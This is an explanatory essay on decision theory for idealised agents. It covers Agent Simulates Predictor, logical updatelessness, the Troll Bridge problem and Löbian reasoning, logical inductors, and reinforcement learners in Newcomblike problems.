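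They credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 work. Dai says in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* that he could not find it there and that, as far as he knows, he was the first to raise it as a difficulty for UDT. Slepnev had listed it as "the stupid winner paradox" among the open problems of decision theory in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Dai believes Drescher arrived at Agent Simulates Predictor by distilling this game, just as Newcomb's problem distils the prisoner's dilemma.

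An agent could protect itself by writing 5 whatever it predicts. Suppose everyone writes 9 against an agent that gives in, so giving in is worth $1. Against an agent that always writes 5, a share r of opponents anticipate its policy and write 5, and the rest still write 9. Always writing 5 is then worth $5 × r on average, which is more than $1 if r is above 0.2. But the agent has to judge the policy by this average. If it first works out that its present opponent has written 9, refusing to give in costs it $1 and gains nothing.

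### Ignoring what one has calculated

An agent can lose by acting on what it knows about the contents of a box, whether it saw them or calculated them. UDT prevents the loss that comes from seeing them by choosing a policy using the beliefs it had before the observation. The natural extension, logical updatelessness, is to choose a policy using the beliefs the agent had before the calculation.

The simplest test replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid if it had found the digit to be even. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Suppose the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is even.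 UDT's usual defence of paying is that the agent should still count the possibilities it has ruled out. The coin could have landed the other way, but an odd trillionth digit would contradict arithmetic, so the agent would have to count an impossibility.

There is also a technical obstacle, because an ideal Bayesian agent is certain of every mathematical truth and so has no earlier state of logical uncertainty to return to. Logical updatelessness therefore needs a theory of logical uncertainty, and the agent's earlier beliefs must be sensible enough to rank policies.

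Garrabrant built a version of the problem for logical inductors in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent takes $5 or $10 after learning a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent but does not know the bit. It can, however, tell what the agent would do if given a false value. The agent also receives a large reward if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

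Suppose the reward is $100. An agent that always takes the $10 gets $10. An agent that takes the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0 gets $110 half the time and $5 the other half, or $57.50 on average. But an agent that already knows the bit has no reason to follow the second policy. If the bit is 0, the agent cannot get the reward, and if it is 1, the agent cannot change what it would have done had the bit been 0. So it learns to take the $10 almost every time.

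People face milder forms of this problem. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer a question, for the same reason that Alice hid her low card from Bob, even though refusing does them some social harm. The problem also makes the agent unstable, because before it learned the bit it would want to commit to taking the $5 on a 0. Garrabrant writes that an ordinary Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy, but that a logical inductor's beliefs have no such prior behind them.

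### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes using an early state of the logical inductor in place of the missing prior. An inductor's probabilities improve as its market runs longer. An agent that will run the market for n steps pauses after a much smaller number, f(n), and uses the prices at that point to choose a policy. It then runs the remaining steps and applies the policy to whatever it has learned.

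In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early market has not yet run the predictor, but it may already have evidence that such predictors usually forecast such agents correctly. Its prices then imply that the box is probably full if the policy is to take one box, and probably empty if the policy is to take whatever looks best after a full calculation. The agent adopts the one-box policy and keeps to it even after working out what the box contains. In Demski's account, the early market's ignorance allows its prices to reflect the correlation between the policy and the forecast.

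The agent can still use its later calculations. If someone offers it money for the correct product of two large numbers, the best early policy is to calculate the product and report it. The method is precise, and the function f determines how updateless the agent is.

Demski nevertheless calls it "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". Its main weakness is the choice of f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, the market's prices are still chaotic and the policy may be absurd. If it chooses too late, the prices already reflect what the agent needed to ignore. No single f is safe against every predictor, because if a predictor is simple enough for the market to run within f(n) steps, the prices may already reflect its forecast.

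Demski asked whether there was a principled way to avoid both dangers. Richard Ngo suggested that the agent could start from an even earlier state, reached after f(f(n)) steps. The same difficulty arises there, since the agent in that state must also be good enough to trust and ignorant enough to be useful.

The method has a further weakness when several agents use it. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a UDT agent as deciding "before" other agents in logical time, an order that depends on whose reasoning takes account of whose. Deciding first is an advantage against an opponent that updates. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. A UDT driver can adopt a policy of never swerving, and an opponent that works this out will swerve. Two UDT drivers cannot both have this advantage, because each would have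 to decide before the other.

Suppose a driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if the other also goes straight, while a driver who swerves gets 2 if the other also swerves and 1 if the other goes straight. If q is the probability that the other driver swerves, going straight has an expected value of 3q and swerving 1 + q, so going straight is better when q is above one half. Two agents that each start with q = 0.6 and immediately commit to a policy will both go straight and get 0, although each would have received 2 if both had swerved. Thinking longer might have corrected their estimates, but each has a reason not to, because an agent that learns its opponent is committed to going straight will want to swerve.

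### How much to ignore

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues that no general rule can remove this conflict. Any fact an agent might calculate can help it act well in situations it has not foreseen, but letting its actions depend on that fact can also give other agents a way to influence what it does. In the number game, the human can dictate the agent's answer because the agent is able to respond to her choice.

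Soto argues against the compromise of learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on those facts, other agents can influence the decision through them. If it doesn't, the agent has decided in advance which facts to use and is therefore updateless.

Defenders of updatelessness object that their theory never requires an agent to avoid information, since the best policy from the earlier point of view already specifies how to respond to each thing it might learn. Soto accepts this description of the theory but worries about the beliefs used to choose the policy. An agent that commits after thinking about bargaining for three seconds relies entirely on what it believed then, and other agents with different early beliefs may have made incompatible commitments. He thinks some kinds of knowledge may prove safe to use in practice, depending on which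 agents exist and how they reason.

The opposing proposal is to be updateless about observations but update on every computation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it would not rush into a commitment before considering how its opponent might respond. It would still cooperate with its copies and pay Parfit's driver. It would refuse to pay when the digit of pi is even, but the proposal's supporters doubt that such cases are common. If one seemed likely, the agent could bind itself beforehand, perhaps by building a different agent to act for it.

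Soto has three replies:

- The line between observation and computation is unclear. An agent might read a digit of pi from a screen or work it out for itself, and it is hard to see why the difference should decide whether it pays.
- Other agents may not observe the same restriction. If they fix their demands without working out what their opponents will do, an agent that responds to every computation will give way to them.
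- A commitment made in advance has to come before the agent has thought much about the problem, so it may be a bad one.

The second reply is the most serious, because the number game shows what such an agent can lose. A supporter of the proposal can accept some of these losses to avoid worse ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will meet opponents that exploit its calculations, compared with how often its own early commitments would lead to conflict. Nobody has measured either frequency.

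### Fair and unfair problems

Perhaps a decision theory should not have to handle Agent Simulates Predictor. No theory can do well on every problem, since a problem could punish every agent except those that choose the alphabetically first action. Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair because the payoff depends only on the agent's choice and predictions of it, not on how the agent chooses. Chris Leong, who posed the question in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, agrees that Newcomb's problem is fair but doubts that the same argument applies to Agent Simulates Predictor. The weak predictor can forecast only agents whose reasoning is simple enough, so two agents that make the same choice may receive different forecasts.

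One reply offered three classes of problem that are fair for UDT: single-player games with chance events, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. All three are essentially equivalent, and Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. This is expected, because the problem depends on limits to computing power that these idealised settings leave out. The commenter had found no satisfactory definition of fairness for ordinary programs.

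Another reply in defense of the problem is to imagine a long series of such games, each with more computing power available than the last. The predictor is a logical inductor that knows how the earlier games went. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the policy, so the problem is fair. This argument works for an agent with a long record, but in Drescher's original problem the predictor can use only its understanding of the agent's program.

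Dai questions the point of defining fairness to exclude this problem. He counts a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and this one captures an aspect of bargaining. Leong answers that life can be unfair, and that he expects a theory that does well here to do badly elsewhere. Dai replies that one could combine two theories by first working out which kind of problem the agent faces and then applying the theory that suits it. The combined theory would do well on both kinds of problem if the agent could safely tell them apart. In the cases that matter here, however, working out the kind of opponent may already reveal the opponent's choice.

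*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that for any agent, one can construct a problem on which some other agent does better. A single loss is therefore weak evidence against a theory. Agent Simulates Predictor is stronger evidence than a problem built to punish one particular program, because the predictor would fill the box for any agent it could prove would take only that box, regardless of the agent's theory.

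## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule keeps a proof-searching agent from rejecting an action merely because the agent can prove that it will not take that action. Sam Eisenstat found a case in which an agent that follows this rule still rejects the better action because of a proof. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) is the standard account and credits the results to Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

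### The programs and the proof

The logical version consists of two programs. Both need a halting oracle, because both depend on which proofs exist.

- **The universe, U(),** runs A(). If A() stays, it returns 0. If A() crosses, it returns 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if PA is inconsistent.
- **The agent, A(),** searches outcomes from best to worst, as proof-based UDT does. It looks for a proof in PA that crossing yields 10, then for a proof that staying yields 10. It then does the same for 0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and stays if it finds none.

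*Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022) explains the argument in plain language, using an agent called Rob. If Rob proved that crossing would destroy the bridge and crossed anyway, he would be inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Inside PA, suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. Such a proof contradicts the payoff in X, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
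3. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10", because the "if" part is false. This is the first sentence the agent looks for, so it crosses. PA can check all this, so it proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it does not. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. PA has proved "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

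The agent also proves that staying yields 0. If PA is sound, the agent finds no proof that another action yields more, so it stays. But PA is consistent, so the troll would have let the agent cross.

Demski's write-up supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The argument above avoids the problem because it applies the theorem only after both suppositions have ended.

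Step 3 depends on the chicken rule, which the search order implements here by making the agent cross if it finds a proof that it will not. This rule also means that PA, if sound, never proves that the agent stays. The agent therefore rejects the bridge without knowing what it will do, unlike the agent that takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem.

### Refusing to cross and being certain of disaster

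Demski objects to what this agent believes about crossing. The agent is certain that the bridge would explode, when it should arguably be uncertain, and it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He does not blame it for staying, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its logic is consistent, which the safety of the bridge depends on.

An agent whose axioms also included "PA is consistent" would prove that crossing yields 10 and would cross. But if the troll checked the consistency of this stronger system instead, the agent would not cross, for the same reason as before.

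The commenter who questioned the use of Löb's theorem had earlier noticed that the argument seems to depend on the last line of the agent's program, which tells it to stay if it finds no proof. If that line told it to cross, the agent could cross without having proved anything good about crossing. Demski found it worrying in itself that an agent's good sense should depend on such a detail. He also suggested changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches its last line, though he had not checked that proof in detail. The agent would then no longer seem to control arithmetic, but it would still reject crossing because crossing would be a sign that its own reasoning was faulty.

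That pattern resembles the smoking lesion problem, in which Susan should not smoke under a simple application of EDT because smoking is evidence of a lesion.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | The lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Action it promotes | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it causes | Cancer | The explosion |
| Reason for abstaining | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing implies inconsistency |

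Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is dissatisfied with the usual one. The two problems are similar because EDT and proof-based UDT both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent already knows, as though the agent had observed it, and working out what follows. The tickle defence does not carry over easily. In the usual problem, Susan may be able to feel her desire to smoke before she chooses, but a consistent proof-based UDT agent cannot first check that its logic is consistent. Demski has often defended EDT against similar objections, but says that his defences do not work here.

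### An agent that can weigh the risk

One would expect an agent that reasons with probabilities to do better, because it could accept a small risk of an explosion. In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability zero to everything that logic refutes and follows three rules:

- If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses.
- If it gives staying probability zero, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

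The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities, and they prevent the 0/0 problem. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crosses either because of the first rule or because crossing has the higher expected utility.
3. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected utility is −10, since the agent's probabilities respect the proof. That is worse than staying, so only the first rule can explain the crossing.
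4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable without the first supposition.

The agent values crossing at −10, so it does not cross. The proof works just as well if an explosion reduces utility by only 0.000001. The agent still refuses to cross, even though crossing would then be worthwhile at any probability of success above about one in ten million. An agent that gave even odds to a safe crossing should value the attempt at almost 5.

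The probabilistic agent refuses to cross because it estimates what would be true if it crossed. It will not cross to gain the 10, so it could cross only through the first rule. An explosion is therefore certain if it crosses, however unlikely the agent thinks that rule is to apply. The cosmic-ray case has the same structure. If the agent did cross to gain the 10, crossing would not indicate trouble and the favourable estimate would be correct, but Löb's theorem commits the agent to the unfavourable estimate. Demski considers the probabilistic agent's choice an outright mistake, though he can see a case for the same choice by the agent that requires proof.

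No real agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski maintains that the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, the agent may cross because it hasn't yet seen the proof, and if it means provable within the agent's limited search, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski agreed that the argument must use the limited sense, but replied that the bounded form of the theorem makes it work under some further assumptions.

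### A learner that crosses for years and then stops

It seems that an agent could settle the matter by crossing a few times and seeing what happens. Epsilon-exploration, which means taking a random action with a small fixed probability, would force it to do so. But Demski regards random exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule. One can get from one to the other in small steps:

1. Take any action that you can prove you will not take.
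2. Take any action to which you give probability zero.
3. Take any action to which you give a probability below ε.
4. Take each action at random with probability ε.

All four ensure that the agent has usable expectations about every action. But an agent that crosses in order to explore is also crossing for a reason other than that crossing is a good idea, so the matching troll blows up the bridge.

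Demski sketched a proof for this version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where a logical inductor supplies the probabilities and the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. The payoff is 5 for staying, 0 for an exploratory crossing and 10 for any other crossing. Suppose the agent has found a proof that crossing in the current round yields 0. In a late enough round, its probabilities reflect that proof, so the policy it thinks best is to stay. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, and the payoff is 0. The proof's existence would thus make its conclusion true. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that the conclusion is provable too.

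An agent that starts with favourable beliefs may cross safely for a long time before it finds this proof. Suppose it explores in 1% of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. While it believes in the bridge, it averages

0.99 × 10 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.005 × 5 = 9.925

per round. After it finds the proof, it crosses only when exploring and averages 4.975. Its experience no longer gives it any reason to reconsider, because every new crossing ends in an explosion.

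Choosing a policy early, which helped in Agent Simulates Predictor, only delays this. The early market must run longer in later rounds for its policies to improve, so it eventually finds the proof too.

Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested considering a market in which a trader who badly wants to cross begins with 90% of the wealth. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears, that trader loses everything at once. *Passing Troll Bridge* later found that such a market probably does end in refusal to cross. The standard algorithm from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) appears to have the same weakness. Once a sentence has a proof, betting on it carries no risk, so a small trader can bet enough to overwhelm everyone on the other side.

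*Passing Troll Bridge* describes a variant that limits how much a trader can buy at once. A safe crossing pays 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5. A trader called the "enforcer" buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and spends all its money before the price falls below 50.5 cents. Crossing therefore looks better than staying as long as the enforcer's money lasts. Traders who bet against it sell shares that usually turn out to be worth a dollar, so they should keep losing money. If the enforcer starts with enough money, the agent very probably keeps crossing.

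This result relies on an unproved conjecture about such betting contests, and on the agent not learning about explosions sooner than it learns about safe crossings. The post calls the method hacky. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) describes it as interesting but unprincipled, because it works by weakening the connection between the agent's beliefs and logic. Strengthening that connection would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse.

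### Learners that do not use logic

A typical reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from past rewards, not from proofs. The troll can still punish it for exploring. If the learner initially assigns crossing a low value, it crosses only when exploring. The troll blows up the bridge each time, so the learner never finds out that crossing deliberately is safe. If it initially assigns crossing a high value, it crosses deliberately, collects the reward and keeps crossing, because no later proof can lower its estimate.

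Demski therefore doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge problem. He thinks a real one must make crossing impossible whatever the agent believed at the start, while still making it seem, as in the original case, that the agent could cross safely. A harsher troll could meet the first requirement by also punishing any agent that has no record of successful crossings. But then no agent could ever build up such a record, and staying off the bridge would be sensible.

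### Short proofs and causally backwards reasoning

Eisenstat devised the original version of the problem, which had no troll or bridge, to refute a proposal about logical counterfactuals. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length can show what would really follow from a false supposition. On his proposal, Q is a genuine consequence of supposing P if "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q". This has some appeal in the five-and-ten problem. One can prove that taking the $10 yields 10 from a few lines of the universe's code, while proving an absurd payoff requires first proving that the agent will not take the $10.

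In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat describes a universe in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. One can show in PA that action 1 would pay 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
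2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and therefore that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

PA has no proof that action 1 would yield anything other than 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would really have received 0 and arithmetic would really have been inconsistent. Most people would expect the agent to have received 10, and even someone who was unsure would hardly be certain of 0.

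Eisenstat finds the fault in the first step, which argues from the action back to the proof search that caused it. This inference is logically valid, but he calls it "causally backwards". CDT performs surgery on a causal graph to prevent such inferences, cutting the arrows that lead into the action. Eisenstat concludes that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to that surgery.

The conjecture still fails if the agent's search is limited to proofs of length n. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10 by running the agent, showing that it takes action 2, and using the fact that the false supposition that it takes action 1 implies anything. But this proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n.

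Patrick LaVictoire proposed a repair in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. He adds the facts one wants to keep, such as the consistency of PA, to the supposition that the agent takes action 1. These premises contradict each other, so everything can be proved from them, but some conclusions need much longer proofs than others. A payoff of 10 follows directly from the universe's code, while a payoff of 0 requires a proof of Gödel's second theorem, so the shorter proof now gives the intuitive answer.

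The method also partly matches how mathematicians think. They can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if a theorem with a very long proof were false, but much less if the theorem has a short proof. The method doesn't explain how mathematicians reasoned sensibly about sets for years from axioms that quickly lead to a contradiction. LaVictoire also meant it for an observer reasoning about an agent, and made no claims about an agent using it to make decisions.

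Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. In *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals*, he says there was "nothing deep" about it, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. The idea has survived in other forms. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers. This requires generalising probability distributions.

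Demski regards proof-length counterfactuals as a generalisation of the chicken rule, and expects them to fail for the same reason. A proof-searching agent without some form of the rule may reject a good action after proving that it will not take it, as in the five-and-ten problem, but an agent that has the rule may reject a good action because taking it would imply that faulty logic had triggered the rule. Demski would not simply drop the rule, because he thinks the first failure is much more common. Avoiding both failures would require some other way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of logical counterfactuals.

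### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that the agent reasons correctly. One summarized the agent's argument as follows: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Anyone who knew the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

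Another reader accepted this inference for an observer but denied that the agent should use it when choosing. The reader argued that the agent should consider only the effects of crossing, and that its choice has no effect on whether its logic is consistent, even though that consistency affects what it chooses. This argument applies causal decision theorists' objection to EDT to facts of logic.

Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against it. In later discussion, he conceded that a player may reasonably take a foolish-looking move as a sign that she will play badly. Her reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish solely because she expects to play badly after it. He could see the agent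 that requires proof as a sensible player, since it never takes a risk it cannot prove safe, but this defense does not apply to the probabilistic agent.

A bolder defence accepts that the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action and the agent takes it, then PA has proved something false about a finite run of a program, so PA is inconsistent. Demski did not find this absurd in itself, but he objected that the agent is certain of the explosion only because of its own certainty, and that it gets less utility by reasoning this way.

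Defenders of proof-based decision theory have also called the problem unfair. In the probabilistic version, the payoff depends on why the agent crosses, so the problem fails the test that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that Newcomb's problem is fair. The complaint is weaker against the logical version, where the troll checks only whether PA is consistent. The result is the same for every agent, so anyone who crosses gets 10.

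One reader doubted that any definition of a "dumb reason" could defeat EDT and spare other theories. If the troll punishes every crossing that the agent could have proved to be bad, no agent gets across, whatever theory it follows. Demski agreed that such a troll would assume from the start that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions. He thinks the definition should suit the theory being tested and describe reasoning that the theory's own supporters would call bad. Someone who evaluates actions by proofs ought to agree that an inconsistent proof system is a bad guide.

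The same reader said he would cross by reflecting that he is generally reasonable and then not thinking about it further. Demski answered that this requires knowing when to stop thinking, which is the unsolved problem behind Agent Simulates Predictor. The harmful proof is short, so the agent may find it before its other beliefs are reliable. The agent also can't safely forget the proof and start again. If it restarts from the same state, it will find the proof again, and if it marks that line of thought as forbidden, it may work out why.

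Perhaps no theory should have to handle Troll Bridge. Demski has said he would rather call the problem too hard than call the agent's expectation reasonable. He does not expect such trolls to be common, but he uses the problem because simple cases, even far-fetched ones, can show what a theory of counterfactuals implies.

Eisenstat instead presented the case as an argument for CDT, in a broad sense that covers any theory whose counterfactuals need not follow logical implication. Such an agent can prove that crossing implies an explosion and still expect crossing to yield 10. The proof would therefore not stop it from crossing, so the Löbian argument fails, and the agent crosses and gets 10. Demski accepts this way of blocking the argument, although he has come to think that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones in the situations it actually faces.

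## Agents that learn from experience

The agents in the Troll Bridge problem refuse to cross because of a proof. An agent could instead learn the value of its actions by taking them and recording the results, without needing the conditionals that cause trouble in proof searches. But it would have no experience of an action it never takes, which is the kind of action the five-and-ten problem concerns.

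### Probabilities from a betting market

To learn about a program's output, an agent needs probabilities for logical facts, but an ideal Bayesian agent cannot be uncertain about such facts. Garrabrant and colleagues obtain these probabilities from a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. Each trader is a program that reads past prices and places orders, and its running time on day n is bounded by some polynomial in n.

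A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits a market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed sum. If a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, for example, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. The trader would risk a limited amount until the theorem was proved, and would then make 50 cents on every share.

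Its prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program could detect. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, their prices rise even when the proofs are too long for anyone to have found yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any trader, they can find prices at which it places no orders, and they combine more and more traders into a single one as the days pass. This works only if each trader's orders change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy below 50 cents, when a share is worth $1, and sell at any other price, when it is worthless. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would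 place orders at every price, but one that switches gradually has some price at which it does neither. An agent that consults the market before acting can create similar sentences about its own actions.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run. It also outputs only prices, so an agent needs a rule for turning them into actions.

### Bets that never settle

The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares expected payoffs conditional on each action. A rich trader can keep it taking the $5 forever by making conditional bets, which anyone can build from ordinary shares.

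Suppose the trader wants to bet, at probability p, that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10. The trader buys one share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" and sells p shares in "the agent takes the $10". If the market's conditional probability is p, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. The result depends on what the agent does:

| The agent | The trader |
|---|---|
| Takes the $10 and gets nothing | Gains 1 − p |
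| Takes the $10 and gets something | Loses p |
| Takes the $5 | Neither gains nor loses |

The agent takes the $5 in every round, so only the last row applies. Traders with better judgement can bet the other way, but they have too little money to move the price, and their bets never pay out either. The market still counts as a logical inductor, because nobody can profit from a wrong conditional price when the condition never comes true. An agent's beliefs can therefore meet this demanding standard while the agent makes the wrong choice every time.

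A commenter on the post pointed out that the five-and-ten problem has an easier solution. The payoff of the $10 is provable, so an inductor that immediately gave proven sentences probability 1 and respected simple logical relations would value it correctly. But the example stands in for problems where the agent cannot prove the payoffs and has to learn them. Another reader suggested making the market assign every action at least a small probability, so that the rich trader would lose its money. The reply was that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes.

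### What exploration teaches

Epsilon-exploration makes the agent sometimes take the $10. Bets about the $10 then settle, and the rich trader loses money whenever they do. A trader that starts with $1,000 and loses $1 each time the agent takes the $10 runs out of money after 1,000 such rounds. The price then becomes accurate, and the agent takes the $10 except when it explores. However, a random action may be disastrous, especially for an agent that makes many decisions.

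Demski and Garrabrant add that exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. If a trader could predict this, it could bet accurately when the agent explores and inaccurately the rest of the time, and so never lose. The agent would then learn that the $10 is good when it is exploring, but would not apply this to its ordinary choices. The agent can keep exploration unpredictable by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

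However, exploration shows the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, and the same action may have different results when the agent takes it reliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, so exploration makes theft look profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that reliably steals.

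*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a more realistic case. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers do not know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the extra time. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers cut them off more often. Careful driving is then slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

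Garrabrant constructs a version of Newcomb's problem that shows how much money an agent can lose this way. The agent keeps the bill it takes, and also receives a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can learn the agent's habit but cannot foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent departs from its habit in 1% of rounds, and the reward is $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5.

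| Habit | Ordinary round | Exploratory round |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | $99 + $5 = $104 | $99 + $10 = $109 |
| Takes the $10 | $1 + $10 = $11 | $1 + $5 = $6 |

Whatever its habit, the agent learns from experience that taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5. It therefore settles on the $10 and averages $10.95 per round, although a habit of taking the $5 would have averaged $104.05. If the predictor could foresee each exploratory round, the agent would instead learn to take the $5, because it would get $105 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10.

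The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent does not expect its random defections, so they earn 3 instead of 2 and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually comes to expect defection, but the agent never connects this change with its own behaviour, because what the opponent expects in a round does not depend on whether the agent explores in that round.

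Garrabrant's agent uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but makes the same choices as CDT. Much like an intervention in a causal graph, a random action that nobody can foresee breaks the link between the action and whatever usually produces it. The prediction depends on that link, so the agent never observes what it would earn by taking the action habitually. The exploring agent at the troll's bridge has a related problem, because the troll punishes only its exploratory crossings.

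### Where value learners settle

Bell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for value-based reinforcement learning. An agent using these standard methods estimates the reward from each action, updates its estimates with experience, and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues study problems in which the reward can depend on both the agent's action and its policy, which specifies the probability of each action.

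In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability p that the agent's policy gives it. The opaque box holds 10 after that forecast and nothing otherwise, and taking both boxes adds 5:

- Value of one-boxing under this policy: 10p
- Value of two-boxing under this policy: 10p + 5
- Average reward of the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

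The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But the learner's estimate for two-boxing is 5 higher than its estimate for one-boxing at every value of p, so it gradually shifts towards two-boxing and earns 5.

A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is among the best available to an agent that follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action it estimates to be best. Standard methods that keep trying every action do produce accurate estimates. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring can remain a one-boxer, because it never discovers that taking both boxes would pay more. The same kind of ignorance keeps Garrabrant's agent taking the $5, but it can be an advantage against a predictor.

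A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities it expects the agent to be in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by a fair coin toss, but a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value cannot do this. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, where the opponent chose using the learner's own probabilities, learners kept moving between the three options in longer and longer phases.

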